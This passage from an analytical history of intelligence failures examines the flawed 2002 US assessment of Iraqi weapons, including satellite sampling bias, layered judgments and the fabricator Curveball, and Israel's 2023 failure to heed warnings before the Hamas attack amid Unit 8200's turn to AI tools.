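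### What the inspectors had supplied

United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, and the American agencies came to rely on them. A CIA official told the Senate committee's staff that the agency had put less effort into recruiting its own sources on Iraqi weapons while the inspectors were there. After they left, the CIA had no agents of its own in Iraq reporting on those weapons. Its four Iraqi sources in 2001 all reported on other matters.

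Inspectors had been able to enter a suspect factory and ask what it made. Without them, the agencies had to rely on satellite pictures of such places, exiles' stories and fragmentary information about Iraqi purchases. Most of the purchases were ambiguous. Chlorine, for example, can be used to make chemical weapons or to treat water.

The agencies became more certain when their poorer evidence should have made them less so. In February 1999 they thought Iraq's production of chemical weapons was "largely dormant", and in December 2000 they put its stockpile at 100 metric tons or less. By October 2002 they estimated 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year".

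Analysts had long expected Iraq to restart its weapons programmes once the inspectors were gone. They had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than any of them had believed, and they did not want Iraq to fool them again. But the Senate Intelligence Committee found that this expectation turned into "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

The inspectors returned in November 2002, four months before the invasion. They visited a vaccine institute that the agencies had listed as a germ-weapons plant and found no sign of weapons work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, concluded that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed, and not for enriching uranium. American analysts decided that the Iraqis had deceived the inspectors. The agencies had badly felt the lack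 of inspections for four years, but analysts no longer used the inspectors' findings to test their own conclusions.

### More photographs, more trucks

In 2000 a group of officials studied how to collect better intelligence on Iraq. American satellites had mostly been supporting the aircraft that patrolled Iraq's no-fly zones, and the group recommended pointing the satellites at suspected weapons sites more often. Imagery collection of those sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, with much of the increase coming in March 2002.

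That same month, analysts began to see trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. They eventually found signs at about 11 sites that some of the cargo might be chemical weapons. The most important sign was a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the late 1980s. At the al Musayyib barracks, one of these tankers stood in a small, guarded storage area while cargo trucks came and went. The Iraqis later levelled the ground there, possibly to hide traces of chemicals.

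Analysts concluded that the Iraqis were moving more munitions than before. But the satellites had not regularly photographed al Musayyib until March 2002, so nobody knew how many trucks had been there earlier.

The inquiries did not publish the number of photographs or sightings, so the figures here are invented. Suppose satellites photograph depot A 20 times in the first half of a period and 30 times in the second. They photograph depot B 20 times, all in the second half. Tankers are present at each depot a fifth of the time throughout.

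| | Photographs, first half | Sightings | Share | Photographs, second half | Sightings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 20 | 4 | 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Depot B | 0 | 0 | unknown | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Both | 20 | 4 | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

An analyst who counts tanker sightings sees them rise from 4 to 10, an increase of 150 percent. Dividing by the number of photographs shows that the share showing a tanker did not change at depot A. If the Iraqis had doubled their use of tankers there, about 12 of the 30 later photographs would have shown one. Depot B has no earlier photographs, so its earlier share is unknown, and an analyst who treats it as zero will think the activity there is new.

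Counting busy sites would have been just as misleading. If each picture has a 20 percent chance of catching a tanker, an analyst has a 36 percent chance of seeing at least one at a site in a month with two pictures, and a 67 percent chance in a month with five. Across 11 equally busy sites, the analyst would expect to mark about four as active in the first month and about seven in the second.

Dividing the number of truck sightings by the number of photographs works only if the photographs are comparable. If managers order extra pictures of a depot whenever someone reports trucks there, the share of pictures with trucks will rise even if the Iraqis' behavior hasn't changed.

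The WMD Commission concluded only that the apparent increase "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra photographs. The Senate committee heard conflicting accounts of whether analysts knew about them. One analyst, who had worked on the 2000 study, said that regular meetings let colleagues tell a real rise in activity from a rise in collection. But two CIA analysts of the region said they had not noticed any increase in collection, and a CIA specialist in biological weapons said that more effort had not necessarily produced more information. Some people evidently had information about the satellites' schedule that others who needed it did not receive or did not absorb.

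### From tanker trucks to 500 tons

Even a correct count would not have shown what the trucks were carrying. Analysts inferred a growing arsenal from the tankers in three steps. They took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons, and the amount of traffic as a sign that Iraq had already issued these weapons to its forces. They then reasoned that Iraq must have made the weapons recently, since it was moving them now.

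Each of the three steps was uncertain. If an analyst is 80 percent sure of each step, given the one before, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. Yet the agencies wrote in the estimate that they assessed Iraq "has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents, which they had chosen by considering what Iraq had made in the past and could probably still make. Both inquiries call this mistake "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward.

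The first step was the weakest. In July 2002 the agency that interprets satellite pictures had cautioned that the tankers might also be present where there were no chemical weapons. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, pointed out that they could be water trucks kept in case of fire, which ordinary ammunition depots also need. Levelling the ground is also a common fire precaution.

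Little else supported the conclusion. The agencies had seven reports from human sources that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, but analysts considered none of them highly reliable and told the Senate committee's staff that they had based their judgment on the trucks. No source had reported a growing stockpile. The upper figure of 500 tons was roughly what Iraq had held in 1991, and the INR analyst thought his colleagues had calculated it "very poorly". He did not dissent, because they had written "as much as" 500 tons, which he found plausible.

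After the war, the Iraq Survey Group inspected al Musayyib and American officials questioned its former commanders. Imagery analysts then looked at the pictures again and concluded they showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

### Curveball

The mistake about biological weapons came mainly from a human source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. While seeking asylum abroad, he told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants to evade inspectors. The service would not let the Americans question him, but it passed its own notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collects intelligence from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him.

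The agencies had previously thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. Largely because of Curveball, they stated with "high confidence" in 2002 that it had them.

He had made it up. He said he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers at one of the plants, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. The office where he claimed to have worked on the programme had fired him in 1995. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and concluded that he was lying. They suspected he had lied to get asylum.

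Warnings about the source had been accumulating for years. In May 2000 an American official managed to meet him and found that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was calling him "out of control". In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true.

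Satellite pictures also contradicted him. In 2001 two foreign services noticed a wall across the path he said the trailers used at one site. American analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to fool the satellites. The analysts believed a human source despite good evidence against him from technical collection.

### Why nobody checked him properly

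Analysts can check whether a human source's story is consistent, technically possible and in line with other information, but the people who collect the reports have to find out whether he had the access he claims, why he is talking and whether anyone else controls him. The Defense HUMINT Service considered itself only a "conduit" and left analysts to judge Curveball. CIA analysts thought his technical descriptions were good and believed him, though a clever engineer could have given such descriptions even if Iraq had never built the plants.

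Some CIA operations officers tried to check Curveball. In the autumn of 2002, the chief of the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service had lunch with one of its representatives, who told him that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. At a meeting in December, one of his subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. An analyst disagreed just as strongly, and the official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst.

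On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council. The division chief says he had warned George Tenet and Tenet's deputy beforehand. Both deny it. The commission did not settle who was right, but it found no sign that anyone had warned Powell.

The agencies attributed their judgment about the mobile plants to several sources, which made it look better supported than it was. Apart from Curveball, each source had supplied a single report. One was an exile whom the Defense HUMINT Service had declared a fabricator in May 2002, but the service had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story after the war.

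Curveball's lies also affected how analysts judged the trucks. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had no large chemical programme. Then they heard about the germ plants and reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

### British sources and the people who checked them

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs agents abroad, had similar trouble. In September 2002 it received a report from what it called "a new source on trial". According to The Independent, the report gave the people writing a government dossier "significant assurance" that Iraq was making chemical and biological agents. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, after discrediting the chain of people who had passed the information along.

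Specialists on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff were the people best able to test the source's story, and they might have caught the problem sooner. But SIS had kept the report from them, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation. Sir Richard Dearlove, then the head of SIS, explained that the service wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed.

After the war, checks also threw doubt on a high proportion of SIS's human sources on Iraq, according to a government statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament. The doubts extended to the reporting behind the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

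Within SIS, "Requirements" officers were responsible for checking what agents reported. According to an article published by the CIA, Lord Butler's review found a structural weakness in this system of quality control, although it attributed most of the failure to circumstances specific to Iraq. Prime Minister Tony Blair accepted the review's conclusions in full. Jones reports in *The wrong prescriptions for intelligence* that Blair also announced that SIS had appointed a senior officer to examine the "resourcing and organisation" of validation. This remedy suggests that the problem lay partly in how many people did the checking and where they stood in the organisation. Checking is easy to understaff because a service with too few checkers can still issue as many reports as before, and may not notice the bad ones until events expose them.

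The American commission found that the CIA's validation of sources sometimes amounted to "checking the boxes". Both the CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service rewarded case officers largely for the number of sources they recruited, which gave them little reason to ask hard questions about the ones they had. This is good evidence that the agencies were weak at validating sources in 2002, but weaker evidence that they had once been better at it, because the commission did not compare them with their predecessors.

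The aluminium tubes involved a different lapse in expertise. US Army rocket specialists told the CIA that Iraq was demanding tubes made more precisely than rockets needed. They did not know how precise the tubes in Iraq's own rockets, or in comparable American ones, had to be. The commission blamed this on their having concentrated almost entirely on Soviet weapons and not looked up the others.

### Whether the agencies bent to political pressure

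Both American inquiries looked for analysts who had changed a judgment under pressure and found none, though many critics had suspected analysts of telling the White House what it wanted to hear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, argued that the sudden shift in the October estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

Analysts admitted that the approaching war affected them. They knew American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case without explaining this to readers of the estimate. But pressure from the Bush administration cannot fully explain the error, because the agencies had begun raising their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, when Curveball started talking and before Bush took office.

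### More sources without more checking

The CIA tried to recruit more human sources before the war. It set up a task force on Iraqi weapons in September 2001, and its new sources led to more than 400 intelligence reports, compared with 90 in 2000. The CIA stepped up recruitment again from the summer of 2002, but according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, none of the sources it gained then provided information on Iraq's biological, chemical or nuclear programmes.

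Even a source with the right information might not have persuaded anyone. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and CIA officers tended to dismiss them as liars or as unaware of the secret programmes. Collectors' written instructions included many questions about the size and location of Iraq's programmes but none about whether they existed.

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that only six or seven senior officials were likely to have known of Saddam's decision to halt Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous. In December 2002 he told his senior commanders that Iraq had no such weapons, but many still believed he had kept some. An agent among those commanders could have passed a careful validation and honestly reported that the weapons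 existed.

The WMD Commission therefore expected the agencies to consider whether Iraq had disarmed, but not to have worked out that it had. In 12 years they had not produced a single paper on the possibility. Without another spy in Baghdad, they could also have found out how often the satellites were photographing al Musayyib, and taken the wall at Curveball's site as a reason to doubt him.

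## Israel in 2023: Unit 8200 and the Hamas attack

Israeli officers in 2023 had a copy of a real attack plan from Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, but were sure nobody would carry it out. Their mistake was the reverse of the one American analysts made in 2002, when they were sure Iraq had weapons that did not exist. At about 6:30 a.m. on Saturday 7 October, Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and attacked army bases, towns and kibbutzim. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

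Unit 8200, the signals intelligence arm of Military Intelligence and the largest unit in the Israeli army, was responsible for intercepting Hamas's communications. Its commanders had spent several years rebuilding it around data mining and AI, and some former officers think this helps explain why the attack surprised Israel.

### Engineers and Arabists

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes the changes. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the unit's systems, many of whom spoke anonymously because the subject is secret.

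One of them told her that by October 2023, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. The share could have risen from 30 to 60 percent without the unit losing any linguists if its total staff had grown by 75 percent. But three people said the unit's leaders had cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders they thought were resisting AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

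Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had already set out his ideas in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book he wrote during a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington and published under a pen name. He predicted that within five years AI could replace 80 percent of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. He also thought AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that slowed the choice of targets in wartime. Two people told Dwoskin that former commanders of the unit met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI".

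Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Sariel took over. It had good reason to, because it was collecting more messages, emails and call records than its analysts could make sense of. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who appointed Sariel, was also enthusiastic about AI.

### What the software could do

Israel's intelligence services had by then put their material into one database, which soldiers called "the pool". A system called the Gospel, built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, searched the pool and suggested the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst checked each suggestion, and a senior officer approved the ones that passed this check. Another program, Lavender, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often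 could raise a person's score.

One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in half an hour. According to Kohavi, analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the new system produced 100 a day.

A list of targets shows where things and people are, but not what Hamas's leaders have decided to do. Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for the American Institute for Defense Analyses based largely on press reports, finds the same imbalance in Israel's wider coverage of Gaza. Israel knew a great deal about Hamas's bases, tunnels and launch sites, but this information was useful mainly for bombing them and gave little idea of when or how Hamas might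 attack.

The software also had trouble with Arabic. Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the system could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic systems misunderstood important slang. These tools date from 2023 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since.

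An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders could not tell from the reports they received whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told Dwoskin. The official was not sure that the people writing the reports knew the difference.

The missing label mattered because agents and algorithms go wrong in different ways. An officer who doubts an agent's report can look into the agent's access and motives. To assess an algorithm's report, the officer needs to know how often the algorithm is wrong and whether it has handled similar cases before. Without the label, the officer does not know which questions to ask, and might also count an agent's story and a software prediction derived from it as two separate sources.

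### Going over a superior's head

Unit 8200 had long allowed even junior analysts to take a warning straight to senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They said an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. They consider this a significant reason the attack came as a surprise.

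It is less clear how AI would have silenced junior staff. Data mining does not stop a sergeant from telephoning a general. Commanders who prized technical findings may have had less patience for one person's reading of the evidence, and three people described such a shift. But Hanauer and Connell attribute the silencing to Military Intelligence's rigid hierarchy and its low regard for women's work, which could have had the same effect in a unit without AI. Some of the anonymous critics may also have lost influence when Sariel reorganised the unit. He declined to comment.

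### What Israel was not collecting

Hanauer and Connell list several kinds of information about Hamas that Israel had given up or could no longer get.

| Source | What had changed | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hamas's walkie-talkies | Unit 8200 stopped intercepting them | Officers thought it a waste of effort |
| Gaza's communications at night and on weekends | Unit 8200 paused collection, and cut the staff covering Gaza, after a decision in 2021 | Iran and other targets had higher priority |
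| Arabic social media and state media | The army downgraded Hatzav, the unit that monitored them, in 2016 and closed it in December 2021 | The army valued open sources less |
| Agents in Gaza | Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had fewer than ever | Israel left Gaza in 2005, Hamas took over in 2007 and few Gazans could work in Israel |

Only the closing of Hatzav looks much like the usual story of machines displacing people. The first two cuts reduced technical collection. Shin Bet lost agents mainly because it lost access to the territory, and Israel then relied more on technology to compensate.

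Unit 8200 had also narrowed its attention within Hamas. The army's own inquiry, summarised in Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, found that for years the unit had mainly tracked senior leaders and had deliberately not actively watched lower-ranking commanders or ordinary fighters. Even on 7 October, when thousands of the attackers' phones and radios were operating inside Israel for hours, Military Intelligence supplied no location data on them.

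Listening to the walkie-talkies might have helped on the day of the attack, since dead attackers were carrying handheld radios. In Israel National News' *Civilian volunteer* (2026), Refael Hayoun, a civilian volunteer who used to listen to Hamas's communications, says he could have heard the attackers in real time if the authorities had not confiscated his equipment months earlier. The radios would probably have revealed less about the planning, because Hamas reportedly used wired telephones for that and may have talked about avoiding war on channels it assumed Israel could hear.

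### Jericho Wall

More than a year before the attack, Israel acquired a 40-page Hamas plan for a mass invasion across the border, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to attack on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications equipment, and then strike kibbutzim and military bases. Hamas followed it almost exactly, attacking on a Saturday that was also a holiday.

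Officers briefed the commanders of Military Intelligence and Southern Command on the plan in May 2022, so it had not been lost in the mass of collected data. That July, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, gave senior officers a presentation called "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas". He described such an invasion as the gravest threat Israeli forces faced in defending the country. Senior officials thought Hamas was incapable of it and did nothing. Israel's Channel 12 later reported that the document itself never reached the army's top leadership or the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

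In 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly only as V., saw that Hamas was practising for the 7 October attack. She was a veteran specialist on Hamas and had compared intelligence gathered over a long period with what the group was doing on the ground. On 6 July she sent an email with the subject line "Death in a Kibbutz, at Any Cost", according to Kempinski (2026), in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*.

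The email described an exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, held in late May while senior Hamas commanders watched. The companies used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. They took over a mock kibbutz and raised Hamas's flag over its synagogue and municipal building. They also rehearsed storming an army base, with orders to execute everyone in it.

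In another message that month, V wrote that Hamas was training "with large forces, for a big event". Several colleagues agreed with her. A lieutenant colonel in intelligence replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." A few days before the attack, she told the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that this was "no longer a plan only on paper".

Her distinction was important because armed forces write many plans that they never use, so a document alone is weak evidence of what they can or intend to do. Repeated training is much better evidence of ability. It also suggests that commanders take the plan seriously, though it does not show whether they have decided to carry it out.

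People with no access to secret intercepts were reporting much the same thing. Hanauer and Connell write that the women soldiers who watched the border saw men in Nukhba uniforms drilling almost every day. Hamas members practised attacking replicas of a tank, an observation post and a kibbutz, and flew drones along the fence. One sentry said people kept approaching the fence with maps, apparently looking for weak spots.

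A human source in Gaza warned Shin Bet of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, at the end of September. Managers considered the source credible but did not pass the report up, because they reasoned that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence". They were relying for confirmation on collection that no longer covered Hamas's radios and was paused at night.

### Why officers did not believe it

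The warnings contradicted the view of nearly all of Israel's leaders that Hamas was too weak for a large ground attack and would not risk the money coming into Gaza from Qatar and from Gazans working in Israel. Ten days before the attack, Netanyahu, his defence minister and the heads of the army and Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation.

The belief suited government policy. Netanyahu had supported the transfers from Qatar, partly because a Hamas government in Gaza weakened its Palestinian rivals in the West Bank. Israel's leaders also worried about other dangers, chiefly Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank. Hanauer and Connell cite figures showing that on 7 October the army had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three at the Gaza border.

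An earlier alarm may have made V's warnings easier to dismiss. According to some reports, Hamas first planned to attack on the eve of Passover in spring 2023, but called it off after noticing changes in the army's deployment. The army treated the episode as a false alarm. If those reports are right, the alarm was accurate and the army's response deterred the attack.

### The last night

On the evening and night of 6 October, five warning signs reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command. They included the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in phones in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. According to Ynetnews, officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, mostly that similar things had happened before. Eli Zeira had explained away Egypt's preparations in 1973 in the same way.

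Officers also thought Hamas was acting out of nervousness that night, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders. They were reassured, too, by how calm the border had been on Friday. After a summer of Friday riots, one duty intelligence officer "had nothing to write" in his daily report.

Officers who explain away such signs one at a time can underestimate the risk of an attack, as a rough calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given morning is 1 percent, and each sign is twice as likely on the night before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to about 2 percent, which hardly justifies waking a division, and an officer who dismisses each sign before looking at the next will never arrive at a higher estimate. Five independent signs considered together multiply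 the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. If Hamas was bracing for an assassination, that fear could have produced all five signs, and together they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Somebody needed to see all five at once to judge which explanation was more likely, but different officers had different fragments, and the commander of the air force received no briefing. The army's investigators concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had had all the information.

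The investigators also found that officers had put too much weight on protecting their sources, as Zeira had with his listening devices. The officers feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel had noticed something. Chief of staff Herzi Halevi and the head of Southern Command therefore did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division over the holiday, and the attackers killed 157 of them.

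### Whether technology caused the failure

Hanauer and Connell think Israel would probably have prevented the attack, or greatly limited it, if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the information they already had. They mainly blame civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, and defence and intelligence leaders for not questioning their assumptions about Hamas.

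V is good evidence for this view. She worked in Unit 8200, so even after the reorganisation the unit employed someone who understood Hamas and reached the right conclusion. Her superiors rejected it, and they might also have rejected warnings from additional agents or linguists.

But recognising a good warning takes expertise, as writing one does. If fewer of the officers above V knew Hamas well, they may have been quicker to accept the prevailing view. Intelligence sources made a similar argument in The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet to establish Islamic studies program*. They said that as intercepts became more precise, the agencies saw less need to understand Islam, and specialists' grasp of the enemy deteriorated. A senior official admitted, "We did not understand how much Hamas hates Israel."

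Roni Numa, a reserve major general, has said something similar in public. Eyal Zamir, who succeeded Halevi as chief of staff, put him in charge of investigating why the army had misunderstood Jericho Wall. In July 2026 Numa told an audience at a Tel Aviv museum that Hamas's plans had been on Israel's doorstep for nearly a decade. He said he was shocked to discover that "very serious people" in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listened to intercepts. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports him explaining that an Arabist understands the culture and can interpret what he hears, while the machine would only translate the words.

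Numa has access to secret files and witnesses and spoke under his own name, so his remarks carry more weight than most of the anonymous claims. But he was describing what people believed the software could do, and he did not say how many listeners it had replaced or identify a message about the attack that it had garbled. V's experience also suggests that misheard Arabic was not the main problem, because she understood what Hamas was doing and explained it in plain Hebrew.

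The army's published replies to Dwoskin addressed the accusation that AI had made the bombing of Gaza after the attack deadlier. The army called this "off the mark" and said its tools had made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. Neither statement addressed the charge that the unit's enthusiasm for AI had weakened its ability to warn.

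Accounts from the war itself give more direct evidence about human checking. Two people said that when the war began, the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a prediction by Lavender from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming the predictions at all. If these accounts are accurate, a rule requiring human review did not ensure much review once officers wanted targets quickly. But the accounts concern the weeks after 7 October, so they cannot explain why the attack was a surprise.

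Israel's trust in technology was clearest at the border. The army's $1.5 billion barrier there had a six-metre concrete wall, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which were meant to reduce the number of soldiers it needed. Hamas had studied the sensors and quickly cut their power or destroyed them. Even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' warning. The barrier's failure helps explain why Israel was so badly defended once the attack began, and confidence in the barrier may also have made an invasion seem less likely beforehand.

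The shift to technical collection therefore looks like a contributing cause. It probably left Israel with fewer people who could challenge a mistaken belief about Hamas, but the belief had other origins and would have been hard to correct anyway. The findings of Numa's inquiry, which was still under way in July 2026, could change this assessment. By September 2024, Netanyahu had refused to set up an independent national commission like Agranat's, and there was still no state commission when the army published its own findings in early 2025.

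### Fifty years after Yom Kippur

The attack came fifty years and one day after the Yom Kippur War began. Milshtein, who once headed Military Intelligence's department for Palestinian affairs, sees the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy in both failures, along with a preference for technology over cultural understanding. Shortly before the attack, senior officials marked the anniversary with speeches claiming that Israeli intelligence had learned the lessons of 1973.

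He considers the failure of 2023 worse in some respects. In 1973, Israel's leaders at least suspected an attack by the last day. In 2023 they were surprised both by the attack itself and that it came from Hamas, which they had considered the weaker enemy.

Uri Bar-Joseph thinks there was far less dissent in 2023 than in 1973, and he says in the same article that the "intolerable conformity" at the top of the army apparently existed in the lower ranks too. His point about the lower ranks is hard to reconcile with V, the colleagues who agreed with her and the border sentries. They may have been a small minority in a very large organisation, but Binyamin Siman-Tov and the other doubters of 1973 were also a minority.

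Military Intelligence still had the unit it set up after 1973 to argue against accepted assessments. Channel 12 reported in January 2024 that, in the three weeks before the attack, the unit's head had warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He said two of his papers had gone to decision-makers throughout the army and government. Readers may find it easy to discount officers whose job is to disagree, because they expect disagreement whatever the evidence.

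The biggest difference between 1973 and 2023 is how Israel handled a spy's warning. In 1973 the prime minister began mobilising within hours of receiving Ashraf Marwan's report, whereas the 2023 report from Shin Bet's source never went beyond the agency's middle ranks. Marwan had supplied secret documents for years, which may be why Israeli leaders took his warning seriously. Israel apparently had no source of that standing inside Hamas.

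### Learning Arabic again

Israel has since begun to reverse some of the changes. Three people told Dwoskin that Unit 8200 was recruiting more Arabic speakers, and Ynetnews' *'Man replaced by machine'* says that their work includes evaluating and criticising the AI systems. That could help with misunderstood slang, provided the people who find errors can get the systems' output corrected or withheld.

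In 2025 Shlomi Binder, the new head of Military Intelligence, ordered a much larger programme. By the end of 2026, all of the directorate's staff were to be trained in Islamic studies and half in Arabic, including engineers whose jobs had never required either. He eventually wants every intelligence officer at brigade and division level to be fluent in Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post. An unnamed senior officer said the courses would not turn soldiers into "Arab kids who grew up in a village" but could instil doubt.

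The army is also reopening Telem, a department that promoted Arabic and Middle Eastern studies in Israeli schools. It had closed Telem six years earlier to save money, and far fewer pupils studied Arabic afterwards. Pupils who start at twelve or thirteen are about five years from military service and will then need further training, so the army will not see the full benefit until well into the 2030s.

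General courses leave some gaps. Intelligence staff have struggled to understand the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has fired missiles at Israel, partly because its members often chew qat, a mild narcotic leaf that makes their speech less clear. Military Intelligence has recruited instructors from the relevant communities to teach the Houthi and Iraqi dialects.

Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the army has also doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given combat brigades their own specialists in human sources, intercepts, imagery and open sources. The main purpose is to help troops find and hit targets faster. Ben Kimon points out that the decisive test will be the next surprise, when Israel does not have the initiative.

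Much less is public about human agents. Shin Bet is responsible for human sources in Gaza, while Military Intelligence's Unit 504 runs agents outside Israel's borders. An Israeli media report in 2024 claimed that Israel was using thousands of informants in Gaza to find Hamas leaders and military sites. Such informants can be useful in a war without knowing anything about the leaders' plans.

In October 2026, three years after the attack, Shin Bet was still preparing its own programme of Islamic studies. Its director, David Zini, wants lecturers and current and former officials to teach staff about Islam and its different interpretations, and to research the subject. The agency already had a respected Arabic institute, which suggests that knowing the language had not been enough. The programme risks simply teaching staff a new fixed belief, such as that Hamas can never compromise, which could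 mislead the agency as badly as the belief that Hamas wanted calm.

Courses also cannot make officers listen to their juniors. On 4 October 2026, at a conference on the lessons of the attack, Zamir gave V an award and told commanders that the army must not allow "people-pleasing discourse, intellectual tyranny, or the suppression of critical thinking", Kempinski reports. His choice of subject suggests that he thinks some staff are still afraid to speak up, though a speech cannot show how many. V received her award after events had proved her right, but junior analysts deciding whether to raise an alarm will probably pay more attention to how their superiors treat colleagues whose warnings turn out to be wrong.

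## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, somebody had useful information beforehand. This was true even of Israel's failure in 2023, which comes closest to the popular story in which agencies replace people with machines, lose judgment, miss an attack and then take years to recover. Unit 8200 still employed someone who saw what Hamas was rehearsing, but her superiors did not believe her.

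| Case | What was cut or neglected | What the technical system showed | What people knew | Where judgment failed | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shift, 1960s and 1970s | Analysis, then some clandestine jobs | Soviet forces in growing detail | White House reviewers saw by 1971 that analysis lagged behind collection | Analysts considered too few hypotheses | No clear end; a similar complaint in 1998 |
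| Israel 1973 | Use of the secret listening devices | Photographs and intercepts of a huge build-up, but silence from the devices | Junior officers suspected war; a spy warned the night before | Analysts were sure Egypt would wait; leaders trusted the silence | Reforms followed, but there was little to rebuild |
| Iran 1978 | Contact with the Shah's opponents | Soviet missile tests | Consuls reported widespread anger | Analysts expected the Shah to crack down if he was in danger | The listening posts were never recovered |
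| India 1998 | Imagery analysts and well-placed agents | Activity that looked routine until the last night | The embassy had reported in 1996 that Vajpayee seemed to favour testing | Officials assumed India would not test | Unknown; similar faults dated from 1974 |
| CIA cuts, 1990s | Case officers, analysts and technologists | Fragments about one hijacker | More than 50 CIA officials could see information on two hijackers | Nobody put them on the watchlist in time | Eleven years, by the director's forecast |
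| Iraq 2002 | The CIA's own agents and the checking of sources | Tanker trucks at ammunition depots | Several sources denied that Iraq had the weapons | Analysts built one uncertain judgment on another | No public measure |
| Israel 2023 | Open sources, radio intercepts and, reportedly, Arabic specialists | Israeli SIM cards coming on in Gaza | An analyst and border sentries described invasion drills | Senior officers thought Hamas was weak and wanted calm | Still under way in 2026; some of it will last into the 2030s |

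### How the four links hold up

The shift from people to machines is easiest to see in the United States before 1971, when agencies treated more data as a substitute for more thought. It also shows in 1998, when satellites took far more pictures than anyone could examine, and in Unit 8200's growing share of engineers. The other cases fit less well. Israel had an excellent spy in Egypt in 1973, the listening posts in Iran needed few staff, and the cuts of the 1990s hit technologists as well as spies. Before 2002, the CIA neglected its own Iraqi sources partly because it relied on inspectors who visited factories in person.

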